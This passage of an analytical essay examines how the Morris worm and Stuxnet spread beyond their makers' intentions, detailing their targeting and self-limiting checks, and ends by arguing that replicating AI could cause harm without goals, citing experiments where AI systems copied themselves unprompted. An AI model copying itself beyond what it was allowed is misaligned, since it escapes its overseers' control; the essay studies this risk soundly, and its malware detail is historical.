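### What Morris intended

The earliest evidence of Morris's plans comes from Cornell's mail logs. Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center, the government body that hosted the workshop on 8 November, found that someone had tested the attack on the mail service from 19 to 28 October. The tests increased on 29 October. Myers believed that the author was now trying to mail the compiled worm, but the mail service could not carry compiled files. On 2 November the author returned with the short program that fetched the rest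 of the worm, and tested or launched it at about 5 p.m. The Cornell commission put the release shortly after 7:26 p.m., so the 5 p.m. run may have been a last test.

Two weeks of preparation make an accidental release very unlikely. They also show that the unauthorised entry was deliberate, since Morris was testing entry. A friend may have known about the project. Meredith quotes an email that Graham sent Morris on 26 October, in the middle of the tests, asking, "Any news on the brilliant project?" The commission could not reach Graham to find out what he meant.

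Nothing in the logs suggests that Morris tested how copies would accumulate, and a small trial might have misled him. In a 2017 mailing-list exchange, *Having been stupid, to deleterious effect of others, I can't find it*, the Unix pioneer Doug McIlroy answered a complaint that Morris had not first tried the worm on an isolated network. McIlroy wrote that such a test would have "proved" the worm safe, because everything would have gone quiet once every host had a copy. McIlroy, who had been a character witness for Morris, added half-jokingly that Cornell should have expelled Morris for failing to appreciate exponentials.

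McIlroy's point about testing holds if the network is small enough. Each copy could infect a given machine only once in 12 hours. With three other machines in reach, it could place at most three new copies in that time, and the one-in-seven draw would produce at most 3/7 of an immortal copy on average, which is not enough to replace the original. With 200 other machines in reach, the average could rise to more than 28. Errors and late quitting would have added copies in both cases, so even the small test might have shown a problem. But the worm could also have settled down on a few machines, and Morris would have learned very little about how it would behave on a campus network.

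The findings suggest that Morris did not intend the overload. The commission, which drew on his computer files, telephone records and interviews with other people, concluded that he probably intended the worm to spread widely but probably did not intend it to destroy data. It found no evidence that he wanted the worm to replicate uncontrollably. The Second Circuit, which had the record of a jury trial, found that Morris wanted the worm to be hard to detect and read so that other programmers could not easily kill it. It also found that he had foreseen that multiple copies would make the worm easier to notice, slow the computer and eventually crash it. He added the reinfection check to prevent this.

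Morris knew that too many copies of the worm would overload a machine, but he misjudged how often they would arrive.

Spafford was less willing to give Morris the benefit of the doubt. He thought Morris might have meant to clog the Internet, and noted that, according to the Cornell report, comments in Morris's code suggested "even more sinister possibilities". Those comments are a reason for caution about Morris's longer-term plans, but the program's design fits badly with the idea that he meant to cause the overload. Someone who wanted to clog machines had no reason to write a procedure for removing duplicates, even a poor one, and every extra copy made the worm easier to find.

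One of the worm's disguises complicates the view that it was designed to put little load on its hosts. Each copy regularly started a new process and ended the old one, so that no single process appeared to have used much computing time. This also restored the copy's priority, which the operating system lowers for programs that have been running for a long time. The worm therefore hid its load better than it limited it. Morris may have cared more about hiding the load, but that is far from wanting the machines to stop.

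### If the worm had worked correctly

The overload also exposed the worm. Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley found it at Berkeley shortly after it arrived because they noticed an unusual load on a gateway. If the reinfection check had worked, only one copy would have lasted on each machine, and the worm would have been much less noticeable. It would still have reached nearly all the same machines. Each copy would have kept guessing passwords, and some sites reported that this method quickly broke more than half of theirs.

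A less disruptive version of the worm could probably have stayed hidden for some time, because people misread or ignored much more obvious symptoms of the real one. Chesnais and his colleagues at the Media Lab mistook the first copies for a local program running out of control, killed them and went out to dinner. Spafford found his machines too overloaded to read his mail, blamed a recurring hardware problem and asked for a restart. Basch saw one warning about a full table and ignored it because he had a course project to finish. GAO's experts thought that a slightly enhanced version could have remained undetected for weeks while it changed information on people's computers. They were describing a destructive program, but a harmless one could have hidden at least as easily.

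New copies of the worm that quit would still have used some of their hosts' processing time, and failed attacks would still have left log entries. Someone would eventually have investigated, and would have had to find out what an unknown program had been doing for weeks rather than overnight. Sites might have disconnected from the network just as widely.

A correctly working worm would thus have caused far fewer crashes, but the infection would have lasted longer. Morris could not have ended that infection either, and he had no working way to track it. After roughly one infection in 15, a copy tried to send a byte to a computer at Berkeley, perhaps to monitor the worm or to throw suspicion on people there, but the code was wrong and nothing arrived.

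## Limits on effect and limits on spread: the checks in Stuxnet's code

Like Morris, Stuxnet's makers had to rely mainly on rules in the code to limit the worm, because they could not send instructions to the isolated computers they most wanted to reach. The rules on the payload were strict enough to limit it to one type of uranium plant, but the rules on copying allowed a very large number of copies.

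### Why Stuxnet copied itself

Natanz enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The plant grouped its centrifuges into cascades of 164. Siemens PLCs controlled the valves and motors, and engineers programmed the PLCs from ordinary Windows computers. To change what a PLC did, the attackers had to get their code onto one of those computers.

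Symantec thought that an insider or a contractor had probably brought in the first copy, perhaps unknowingly, on a removable drive. The worm would then spread through the organisation's local network. Most of the computers that engineers used for PLCs were not on any network, so the worm would have to reach them on another removable drive, when somebody carried files over. The attackers could not choose which drive or when, but if the worm copied itself to enough drives, one of them would probably end up in the right computer.

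The makers kept some ability to change the worm after release. When two infected computers on the same network had different versions, the one with the older version installed the newer one. An update could therefore pass from a connected computer to isolated ones, though the makers might never learn whether it had arrived. McDonald and colleagues concluded that the worm was autonomous because it had to work on isolated networks, where detailed remote control was impossible.

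### Which machinery the payload attacked

The versions that investigators found in 2010, numbered 1.x, attacked centrifuges by changing their speed. On an infected computer with the Siemens software, Stuxnet looked for one model of controller, the S7-315-2. It then searched the controller's configuration for a particular communications module and at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor. The converters had to be made by Fararo Paya in Tehran or Vacon in Finland. If any of these conditions failed, this payload did not modify the controller.

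Even on a matching controller, the code delayed the sabotage. It first monitored the converters and counted readings, for which the expected range was 807 to 1,210 hertz. Symantec calculated that the count would take about 13 days to reach its threshold. The code then raised the motors to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, and slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) gives the normal speed of these centrifuges as 63,000 revolutions per minute, or 1,050 hertz, which is well inside the expected range.

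The number of converters alone would not have identified a uranium plant. Thirty-three is far fewer than the 164 in a cascade, and Symantec noted that water systems, ventilation and gas pipelines also use frequency converters. The speed condition protected such sites better, because ordinary pumps and fans run at frequencies much closer to the 50 or 60 hertz of mains electricity.

Version 0.5 attacked different equipment and had stricter conditions. It closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and it acted only on a larger controller, the S7-417. McDonald and colleagues found that it read the labels engineers had given each device in their project files. A label had to name a module between A21 and A28, one of 18 cascades, and a position that fitted a cascade of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Public descriptions of Natanz mention modules A24, A26 and A28. The code then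 waited for the plant to run steadily. One condition was that a single cascade had been operating for more than 35 days, or all of them for more than 297 days combined. The code also checked the labels again whenever an engineer loaded a new configuration onto the controller.

These effect limits protected other factories, but the attack needed most of them anyway, so even a saboteur with no concern for bystanders would have had good reason to write much the same checks. Commands meant for one layout of valves would probably have failed on another and might have exposed the operation. Langner thought the pressure attack was so specialised that any change in configuration could have made it useless, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade.

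The limits on effect also had gaps. Version 0.5 forced an infected Windows computer to crash and restart 20 days after installation, whether or not it had any connection with centrifuges. The 1.x versions still contained an unfinished copy of the pressure attack. Symantec found that when an engineer updated an S7-417 controller, the worm could write parts of this attack onto it, apparently without first checking for the equipment at Natanz. Those parts could not start because a function was missing. But if the controller already had a data block with a certain number, the worm could change three values in it and perhaps disrupt whatever the controller was running. Symantec described this possibility but reported no case of it.

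### The rules on copying

Analysts have described Stuxnet in nearly opposite terms. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) called it one of the most tightly controlled pieces of malicious software ever found. *Stuxnet Under the Microscope* (Matrosov, Rodionov and colleagues), from the security company ESET, called it only "semi-targeted", because its payload had a narrow target but the worm spread indiscriminately. The two descriptions are compatible if the first is mainly about the worm's effects and the second about its spread.

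Copying by removable drive had the most rules. Besides the limit of three computers per drive, an infected computer copied the worm to a drive only during the first 21 days after its own infection, and only if the drive had at least three files and five megabytes free. Antiy's *Follow-up Analysis Report on the Stuxnet Worm* likewise found that several stored settings determined whether the worm infected a drive. The makers could change these settings without rewriting the program, and in the April 2010 version they set a later end date for drive infections.

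According to Symantec's list of settings, an infected computer stops infecting drives after 21 days. Symantec describes no rule that would make the worm erase itself from the computer then, so the survival of older copies does not show a fault. Several writers have misdescribed this rule. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in October 2010 that the worm was supposed to spread from a USB stick to only three more computers and then erase itself after 21 days, but did not, and he suggested a programming mistake. Raymond and colleagues cited him when they wrote that both controls did not work.

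The three-computer rule probably worked too. Symantec's infection records mostly show each computer infecting only one other, which Symantec attributed partly to this rule. But Symantec thought missing samples were probably a larger cause, so the records are weak evidence either way.

Over a network, the worm could spread only between computers on the same local network, through shared folders, two flaws in Windows, and servers running a Siemens database. Langner stressed that, unlike many other worms, it never tried random Internet addresses. Symantec mentions no limit on how many computers one copy could infect over its local network.

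The 1.x versions stopped infecting computers after 24 June 2012. Each copy applied this limit locally by checking its host's clock. All copies had the same stop date, so they did not need to communicate for the check to limit how long the whole population could spread. The check did not limit how many copies could exist by that date. It also did not end the sabotage, because Langner found nothing in the worm that could disable its code once it was on a controller.

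The worm also checked the Windows registry, the system's database of settings, and did not install itself if one entry had the value 19790509. Raymond and colleagues took this as a test for an existing infection. Symantec thought it could be either that or a "do not infect" sign. The second seems more likely to me because Symantec also describes a separate check for existing infections.

The makers could have used such a marker to keep the worm off their own computers, but it could not protect anyone else until an analyst found and published the number.

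### Restraint, stealth or compatibility

The rules that restricted copying may have had purposes other than sparing other people's computers. A worm that spreads less is harder to find, and some of the rules only kept Stuxnet off computers where it would not have run properly.

| Rule | What it restricted | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three computers per infected drive | Spread by drive | Restraint or stealth |
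| 21-day window for infecting drives | Spread by drive | Restraint or stealth |
| Local networks only | Range of hosts | Restraint, stealth, or no need to go further |
| No infections after 24 June 2012 | Duration | Restraint or stealth |
| Registry marker | Marked computers | Protecting the makers' own machines |
| One Windows flaw used only if antivirus data predated 2009 | One network method | Stealth |
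| No installation on 64-bit Windows | Range of hosts | Compatibility |

The antivirus rule is the clearest example of a check meant to avoid detection. Another widespread worm, Downadup, had used the same Windows flaw, so up-to-date security software was more likely to recognise an attack that used it. Stuxnet's spread through this flaw also had its own end date, 1 January 2030, which had no practical effect because the general stop date came first. The 64-bit rule spared many computers, but it was probably included only because parts of the worm could not run on them.

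The drive rules are harder to interpret. In Computerworld's *Why did Stuxnet worm spread?*, Liam O Murchu of Symantec said it was clear that the attackers "did not want Stuxnet to spread very far". That is a reasonable conclusion from the code, but it doesn't explain their motive. Matrosov and colleagues pointed out that malware becomes less useful as it becomes more common, because people notice it and protection improves. The attackers therefore had a selfish reason to keep the worm close to its target.

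Hot Air's *Stuxnet and the shadow war against Iran's nuclear program* (2010) quotes Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, as saying that the stop date suggested a state "with a series of lawyers involved". The same article says the makers may have set the date because they hoped the worm would disappear before anyone found it, or because they wanted to limit their liability if someone did.

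Several worms had already limited their spread, although Clarke also said that he had never heard of one that did. Raymond and colleagues list Code Red II, which stopped on 1 October 2001, Welchia, which stopped on 1 January 2004, and MyDoom, which stopped spreading on 12 February 2004. Melissa, an email virus from 1999, sent itself to only 50 contacts from each address book. Lawyers probably reviewed none of these, so a stop date is weak evidence of legal advice.

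The stop date may have a more routine explanation, which is that the makers gave the worm a three-year life. They compiled the first known 1.x version on 22 June 2009, three years and two days before that date.

### How the later versions spread more widely

Version 0.5 spread only through project files for Siemens's Step 7 software. These files could travel on a drive or by email, but a computer without the software could store an infected file without becoming infected. This restricted the range of hosts more tightly than any of the later checks, although it was a result of how the worm spread, not a separate rule.

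The June 2009 version removed that restriction. It could still spread through project files, but also over local networks and through removable drives to computers that had never had Siemens software. To spread through drives, it relied on Autorun, the Windows feature for starting programs from a drive. The March and April 2010 versions instead used a flaw in Windows shortcuts that ran the worm as soon as somebody viewed the drive's contents. The drive limits therefore came with a much less selective method of spreading than the one in version 0.5.

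Version 0.5 stopped infecting computers on 4 July 2009, less than two weeks after the makers compiled its successor. It was due to stop contacting its servers earlier, on 11 January. Somebody had submitted a copy of version 0.5 to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, so the makers had probably chosen the stop date long before the new version was ready. The stop date did not prevent them from releasing another version with looser limits.

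It is uncertain why the makers loosened these limits. Roel Schouwenberg of the security company Kaspersky guessed in the Computerworld article that the 2009 version had failed to reach its target, so the makers gave up some stealth for a better chance of success. O Murchu agreed that this was possible but said the code contained no clear clues. Schouwenberg, speaking before anyone had identified version 0.5, thought the big increase in ways to spread came in 2010. The comparison by McDonald and colleagues shows, however, that most of the network methods were already present in June 2009.

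Langner, who knew about version 0.5, offered two explanations for the earlier change. The attackers might have lost the ability to put the program directly on the computers of people with access to the plant. Or contractors they could not reach directly might have built the new target, the system that drove the centrifuges' motors. In both cases they would have needed a worm that could spread between computers by itself. He also thought the attackers had become less worried about discovery, which would help explain why they accepted a worm that was easier to detect. McDonald and colleagues inferred from the change of strategy that version 0.5 had not fully achieved its makers' goals. Neither they nor Langner could establish whether it had done any damage.

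### Why three computers per drive did not limit the total

The three-computer rule limited each infected drive to three infections, but no copy had a count of the other infected drives. If each infected computer infects one new drive, as in the earlier example, new infections triple with each generation, and the tenth generation adds 3^10, or 59,049.

The total after ten generations is 88,573 computers, including the first. This is close to the 100,000 infected computers that Symantec counted, but the calculation does not explain that figure because the real worm had several starting points and other ways to spread.

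Whether an infection grows or dies out depends on its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new infections that one infection causes. If an infected computer infects *d* drives on average, each drive infects *k* computers, and the computer infects another *n* over its network, then

*R* = *dk* + *n*

Containment requires *R* to stay below one. An infection that starts on one computer then reaches an average of 1/(1 − *R*) computers in total, which is two when *R* is 0.5 and ten when *R* is 0.9.

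Stuxnet's code limited *k*, the number of computers each drive could infect, to three. With no network spread and every drive using all three infections, containment would have required *d*, the average number of drives that picked up the worm from each infected computer, to be less than one third. The 21-day window would have reduced *d*, but the code set no maximum for it, and it depended mostly on how often people plugged in drives. Even a limit of one computer per drive would not have guaranteed containment, since a computer that infected two drives could still cause two new infections.

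Real growth would be slower than in the ten-generation example. Colleagues tend to pass drives among the same few computers, so many drives would return to machines that already had the worm, and some would never reach the limit of three infections. However, Symantec's list of conditions does not permanently exclude a drive that has reached that limit, so another infected computer might later put the worm back on it.

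The network methods could make the drive limit much less effective. If one infected computer in ten infects a drive, and each drive infects three computers, then *R* is 0.3 without network spread, and the infection dies out after reaching an average of 1.4 computers. Now suppose that each computer belongs to a local network of 20 vulnerable machines, and that the worm infects them all. Two of the 20 then infect drives, which infect six computers elsewhere. If those six are on separate, uninfected networks, each infected network leads to six more, even though people use drives no more often and each drive still infects only three computers.

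## Whether Stuxnet escaped: its spread to computers around the world

Stuxnet spread from one company's network to another's, in at least one case leading to thousands of infections. Two sets of records show parts of its route. Infected computers reported to the makers' servers, which allowed Symantec to count them, and each copy carried a history of the computers it had passed through, which allowed investigators to trace where infections had begun. These records fit badly with the best-known story about Stuxnet, that it escaped from Natanz by mistake. They are less useful for working out what its makers expected.

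### Counting the infected computers

If an infected computer could reach the Internet, it sent the control servers an encrypted message with its name, its network addresses, its version of Windows and whether it had the Siemens Step 7 software. Symantec began monitoring this traffic on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers behind more than 40,000 Internet addresses. Of these computers, 60 per cent were in Iran.

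The count leaves out computers with no Internet connection. It also began nearly 13 months after the 1.x versions started spreading, so it misses infected computers that their owners had wiped or replaced by then. From 22 August Symantec saw no new infections in Iran, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers. The worm may well have continued to spread there, in which case Iran's real share was higher than 60 per cent.

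Later sources give larger totals. *Stuxnet* (2014), from the Russian security company Kaspersky, mentions hundreds of thousands of infected computers. The journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a book about the worm, told a congressional hearing that it had reached millions, though she said the exact number is unknown. Neither gives a source for the larger figure, so Symantec's count is still the best available, though it is probably a minimum.

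### Tracing infections to their source

Each copy of the worm carried a log of its whole route. If it spread from computer A to B, then to C and D, a sample from D would also reveal A, B and C, even if no investigator had examined them. Symantec could therefore identify about 12,000 infections from 3,280 samples, on networks with 1,800 different domain names. According to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*, Symantec noticed the time stamps in November 2010 but had too few samples to learn much from them until other antivirus companies sent theirs.

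Symantec did not name the five organisations where the ten initial infections occurred, but Kaspersky later identified them, mostly from domain names in its own collection of more than 2,000 files.

| Organisation | Business | First infections |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Industrial automation | 23 June 2009, 26 April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | 28 June 2009, 23 March 2010, 13 May 2010 |
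| Neda Industrial Group | Industrial control systems | 7 July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | 19 July 2009 (Kaspersky gives 7 July) |
| Probably Kala Electric | Making and testing centrifuges | Three computers on 11 May 2010 |

The 12,000 infections are about an eighth of the 100,000 that Symantec counted. Dark Reading wrote that all 100,000 could be traced to the same ten machines, but the samples are not enough to establish that. A branch of the infection can be detected only if somebody recovers a copy from it, and few copies of the June 2009 version turned up. Symantec also warned that some of the times could be wrong, because the worm relied on each computer's clock. Langner (2011) could not verify the analysis without the data but thought it plausible. Kaspersky's later work supports the analysis, although the two companies may have had many of the same files.

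Neither set of records contains much information about Natanz itself, because the computers there had no connection to the control servers and an Iranian nuclear plant was unlikely to send infected files to foreign antivirus companies.

### The infection that spread furthest

The March 2010 version caused 69 per cent of the traced infections, or about 8,300. Symantec found only one initial infection with that version, so all of these seem to descend from a single computer at Behpajooh. That computer may have been a laptop, since Kaspersky found that its network address changed six days later.

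On 24 April the worm passed from Behpajooh's network to one that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Mobarakeh used many computers and dealt with dozens of other companies. Kaspersky thought this was why the worm reached thousands of systems within two or three months. By July this branch of the infection had spread to companies in Russia and Belarus.

Most of the other starting points led to far fewer known infections. In the logs that Kaspersky had, the worm never left Neda or Control-Gostar Jahed. Even at Behpajooh, the copies planted in June 2009 and May 2010 hardly spread. The May result is odd because the version planted then, from April, was almost identical to the March one. Symantec suggested that the March copy might have started in a department with looser security, or that the recovered samples were unrepresentative. Timing may also have mattered,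 since the March copy had a seven-week head start on the May one and antivirus companies were detecting the worm by mid-July.

If the difference is real, the reproduction number depended heavily on where a copy landed. The makers could not have learned by testing the code that one contractor's laptop would carry it into a steelworks.

### The engineer's computer

In Sanger's account, the worm was never supposed to leave the machines at Natanz. An error in a new version let it spread to an engineer's computer when he connected it to the centrifuges. When he later went online, the worm failed to detect that its surroundings had changed and began copying itself around the world. If this is right, the spread was plainly an escape, because a limit its makers relied on had failed.

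The best evidence for this account is that Sanger's sources had taken part in the programme and could know what the makers intended. Sanger also told WGBH that he and his colleagues had first thought intelligence officials released the worm outside Natanz, hoping it would get in, but later decided that this explanation "had it backward".

The details of Sanger's account are hard to reconcile with Stuxnet's code. Langner pointed out that an infected controller held only the payload, without the part of the worm that infects computers, so the engineer's computer could not have caught the worm from the centrifuge equipment. It might have caught it from another computer or a USB drive in the plant, so Langner's objection rules out the route that Sanger described but not every leak from Natanz. Analysts have also not described any rule that confined the worm's copying to Natanz, so it is unclear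 what check of its surroundings could have failed.

Langner also rejected the idea that Stuxnet spread across the open Internet. He thought contractors had carried it on their laptops from one client to the next, where other contractors picked it up. Remote connections between company networks could then take it abroad.

The infection histories are stronger evidence against Sanger's version. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reported that Liam O Murchu of Symantec had concluded from them that every infection originated outside the plant. This does not quite rule out a leak, because a copy that entered Natanz and came out again would still have a contractor as its origin. But in Kaspersky's reconstruction, the largest branch went directly from Behpajooh to the steel company in April, before the summer when, in Sanger's account, officials learned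 of a breakout. A leak from Natanz could have added to the spread, but the records can be explained without one.

The officials may have been mistaken. Sanger quotes one of them telling President Obama, "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis." The same official did not know whether the Americans had taken part, which suggests that the people briefing the president were still guessing.

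### Contractors as carriers

Zetter, in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from her 2014 book, describes the worm travelling the opposite way, into Natanz. The attackers infected companies with some connection to the plant so that their employees would unknowingly carry the worm in on flash drives. Goodin (2014), in *Stuxnet Worm Infected High-Profile Targets Before Hitting Iran Nukes*, noted that this contradicted Sanger's story, which had become the popular one.

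The choice of companies supports Zetter's account. Most of them installed or programmed industrial control systems, and Behpajooh had fitted a steel plant with several of the Siemens products that Stuxnet searched for. The attackers also infected Behpajooh with all three known 1.x versions, and infected the same computer at Foolad Technic twice, ten months apart. Chance infections would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

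If the contractors were carriers, the worm had to leave their networks to reach Natanz. It could not distinguish Natanz from a contractor's other customers until it had copied itself to their computers and checked for the right controllers. So the plan made some infections at steelworks and power companies very likely.

Several sources that accept this account still describe a loss of control. Symantec wrote that the worm "clearly escaped the original organizations" through those organizations' work with partners. Kaspersky blamed "certain errors or design flaws" but did not identify any. In *Fully Operational*, her testimony to Congress, Zetter (2025) said that the attackers "got reckless" and added too many ways to spread. The extra methods must have helped, but they cannot fully explain how far the worm spread if the April version, which had nearly all the same ones, spread so much less.

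Whether Stuxnet escaped depends on how many outside infections its makers intended to allow. If they meant the worm to reach only a few contractors, their customers and Natanz, its spread to more than 150 countries far exceeded that scope. Nobody outside the operation knows whether they set a limit or what it was.

### Whether the makers expected wider spread

Langner thought Stuxnet's makers had clearly expected the worm to reach outsiders and accepted this. His main evidence was that infected computers sent their names and addresses to the control servers, which would let the makers follow the spread closely. These reports could also identify the contractors' other clients, and perhaps nuclear sites that the attackers did not know about. According to Kaspersky, the worm also collected information about Step 7 projects, so a factory with no centrifuges might still have been worth infecting.

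The timing gives this view some support. The June 2009 version had been out for about eight months when the makers compiled the March version, which spread more easily. By then, any connected computers it had infected could have reported back to the makers, who still did not restrict the next version's spread.

But the reports would have been useful even if the makers expected the worm to stay within a few Iranian companies, since they would have wanted to know whether it was getting closer to Natanz. The three-computer limit on USB drives is also hard to explain if they did not care how far it went. Spreading widely put the operation at risk of discovery. Langner suggested that discovery might have had advantages for them, such as showing other countries what the United States could do, but said it was unknown whether they had wanted this.

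Stuxnet's worldwide spread was a reckless release, not an escape, if the makers foresaw and accepted it. Most likely, it was a mix of the two. The makers probably expected some infections outside the target, because their plan depended on outside companies, but underestimated how many there would be. In that case, the infection of an Iranian steelworks would be a consequence they had accepted, while the tens of thousands of infections abroad would count as an escape. This is an inference, because the makers have not publicly explained their actions. Seed Daily's *Chevron says hit by Stuxnet virus in 2010* (2012) reported that neither the United States nor Israel had officially acknowledged the programme.

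### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

The later versions could have reached the plant through the contractors. But Zetter dates the first infection at Natanz to late 2007, when the only known version was 0.5, which could not spread by itself from computer to computer. Somebody may have brought that version in by hand.

Journalists have identified two people who may have released the worm. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* cites a 2019 Yahoo News report that a mechanic released it. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant named Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence in 2005. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* summarises the newspaper's two-year investigation, in which one source said that the worm entered Natanz on a water pump that van Sabben installed.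 Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, would not confirm the method because it was still classified.

Cyber Daily dates van Sabben's visit to 2007 and says the pumps carried an early version of Stuxnet, so even if De Volkskrant is right, he did not cause the 2010 spread. But his story could help explain why the makers changed their method. He died in a motorcycle accident about two weeks after a trip to Iran at the end of 2008, and the first version designed to spread through contractors appeared the following June. This timing would fit Langner's suggestion that the attackers had lost direct access to the plant's staff, but no one has shown a connection.

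Zetter testified in July 2025 that the attackers had needed an insider to deliver the code physically, but she did not identify the person or the method.

### Harm to other organisations

The companies that the attackers used as carriers noticed problems early. On 22 July 2009, two weeks after the worm reached Neda, one of its engineers wrote on a Siemens forum that every PC at his company was producing the same error in a Step 7 file. Zetter reports that the engineer had correctly worked out that flash drives were spreading the problem and that discs were safe. He and his colleagues scanned for viruses and found nothing. Nobody in the discussion seems to have solved the problem, and almost a year passed before a security company identified the worm.

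Elsewhere the main harm was probably the time people spent finding and removing Stuxnet. No reliable total exists, but if each of 100,000 computers took half an hour to check and clean, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work for one person. Because the work was spread over so many organisations, most of them might have lost only a few hours. Plants that had to inspect their controllers or halt work would have lost much more.

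The best-known example is the American oil company Chevron, which found Stuxnet on its network in 2010 and, according to SecurityWeek's *Stuxnet Infected Chevron's Network 2010*, dealt with it without incident. Chevron acknowledged this publicly only two years later. *Stuxnet Infected Chevron* (Rozenshtein, 2012) reports that the worm apparently caused no damage there and that other companies were probably affected too. Mark Koelmel, a Chevron manager, told the Wall Street Journal that he doubted the US government realised how far the worm had spread. He was presumably guessing, since any infected computer that could reach the control servers would have reported its address.

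### Exposure and imitation

The spread also hurt the makers. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, found the worm's files while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting. Within months analysts around the world had analyzed the program in detail. In August Iran blocked the control servers, so the makers could no longer monitor infections or send updates.

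According to WGBH, Obama asked whether the code could damage other computers when he learned that it had spread beyond its target. He let the attacks continue, but because the code had been exposed, anyone could now study Stuxnet's methods. Langner thought attackers could learn a great deal from it, including how to take over a controller while its normal program appeared to keep running, and how to get into a well-guarded plant through its contractors.

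Zetter said that experts had expected many copycat attacks after 2010, but that the first ones of comparable seriousness hit Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. In the 2015 attack, the attackers cut power to about a quarter of a million customers by issuing commands themselves in real time. In 2017 the Triton attack targeted the safety system at a Saudi petrochemical plant, much as Stuxnet had disabled one at Natanz.

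It is hard to say how much Stuxnet influenced these attackers. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told the same hearing that some countries were already developing this kind of expertise before people learned of the worm. Some of the worm's methods were not new either. Symantec found that another program had used the Windows shortcut flaw by November 2008, and a magazine had published details of the print service flaw in April 2009. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports an even earlier case of self-spreading sabotage. The security company SentinelOne found that Fast16, which tampered with high-precision calculations and may also have been American, was used in a 2005 attack.

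Stuxnet's discovery probably gave later attackers ideas and saved them some work. But they chose their own targets and wrote their own programs, so the damage they did counts as misuse or imitation, not as part of Stuxnet's escape.

### Centrifuges lost at Natanz

The usual estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges goes back to the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), the institute examined why Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of this type often broke, but the institute said that these losses exceeded expectations. It called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, though questions remained because parts of the attack sequences and the control system's possible responses were unknown. Langner added that nobody knows how many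 controllers the worm infected, so the problems of 2009 could have had a completely different cause.

Zetter gives a similar number, 984, but it is the drop in the number of centrifuges enriching uranium between June and November 2009. Because 984 is exactly six cascades of 164, it seems to be the total number of centrifuges in cascades that Iran had stopped supplying with gas, including any that still worked.

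Sanger's figure of nearly 1,000 is harder to match to a known version of the worm. His sources dated that attack to the weeks after the worm's discovery in 2010, but the last version Symantec found was from April that year. People still repeat the number despite these doubts. In the official record of the 2025 hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), the chairman says that Stuxnet reportedly destroyed a thousand centrifuges.

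### Whether Stuxnet damaged machinery elsewhere

No one has publicly confirmed any physical damage from Stuxnet outside Natanz. Zetter testified that it sabotaged no other systems, and the payload's checks give good reason to believe her. But damage could have gone unreported, because most infections were in Iran, where factory operators with a faulty controller might not have suspected a worm or told foreign investigators if they did. Symantec had also found that the worm could alter some controllers without first checking that they belonged to the right plant.

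The limits on the worm's effects therefore appear to have held, with that one gap, while it spread to about 100,000 computers, most of which were of no use to the attack. The limits could not prevent the cost of cleaning those computers or the exposure of the operation, because neither depended on the payload running.

The wide spread also made the effect limits more important than they would have been in one plant. If a payload's checks wrongly clear one host in 10,000, the chance of any mistake on ten hosts is about one in a thousand, while the expected number of mistakes on 100,000 hosts is ten. A maker who loosens the spread limits but keeps the same effect limits relies on those checks to be right many more times.

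## Whether catastrophe needs intent: the argument drawn from worms

Morris didn't want to crash anyone's computer, and Stuxnet's makers had nothing to gain from most of the 100,000 computers it infected. Cases like these suggest an argument about AI:

1. A program with no mind or goals can copy itself and cause harm that its maker did not aim at.
2. The size of that harm can depend on how the program spreads rather than on what anyone wanted.
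3. Such harm can reach catastrophic size.
4. Some AI systems could be replicators of this kind.

Therefore, serious risk from AI does not depend on AI having a mind or goals.

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a major war or pandemic, with mass deaths or lasting damage to whole countries. The two worms support the first two premises fairly well and the third hardly at all. The fourth needs evidence about AI itself. For example, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting.

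### What counts as a goal

The worms had goals in a loose sense. The Morris worm tried to infect computers, and Stuxnet searched for one kind of uranium plant. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have drives that persist from one situation to the next and serve a self that the creature tries to preserve, while digital systems have narrow targets that somebody programmed. The worms had goals only in the second sense.

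*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) instead identifies goal-directed things by whether they act to counteract disturbances. Living things do, but a ball pushed off course does not come back by itself. By that test alone, the worms at Xerox PARC look slightly goal-directed, because their segments replaced any segment that stopped reporting. Heylighen would probably attribute that goal to the researchers, since he argues that today's AI systems also get their goals from outside.

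The first premise is safest if "goals" means outcomes that a system can represent and plan towards. None of these worms could do that. The Morris worm had a fixed set of ways into a computer, and if administrators closed all of them, it could not look for another. This meaning also narrows the conclusion to the claim that serious risk does not depend on AI that plans.

On this reading, the Morris worm is a clear example of the first premise, since Morris had written a check to prevent the overload that his worm caused. Stuxnet is a weaker example because its makers intended the sabotage and may have accepted some infections elsewhere. The harm they did not aim at was mostly the time that other people spent removing the worm.

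### How spread affects the size of the harm

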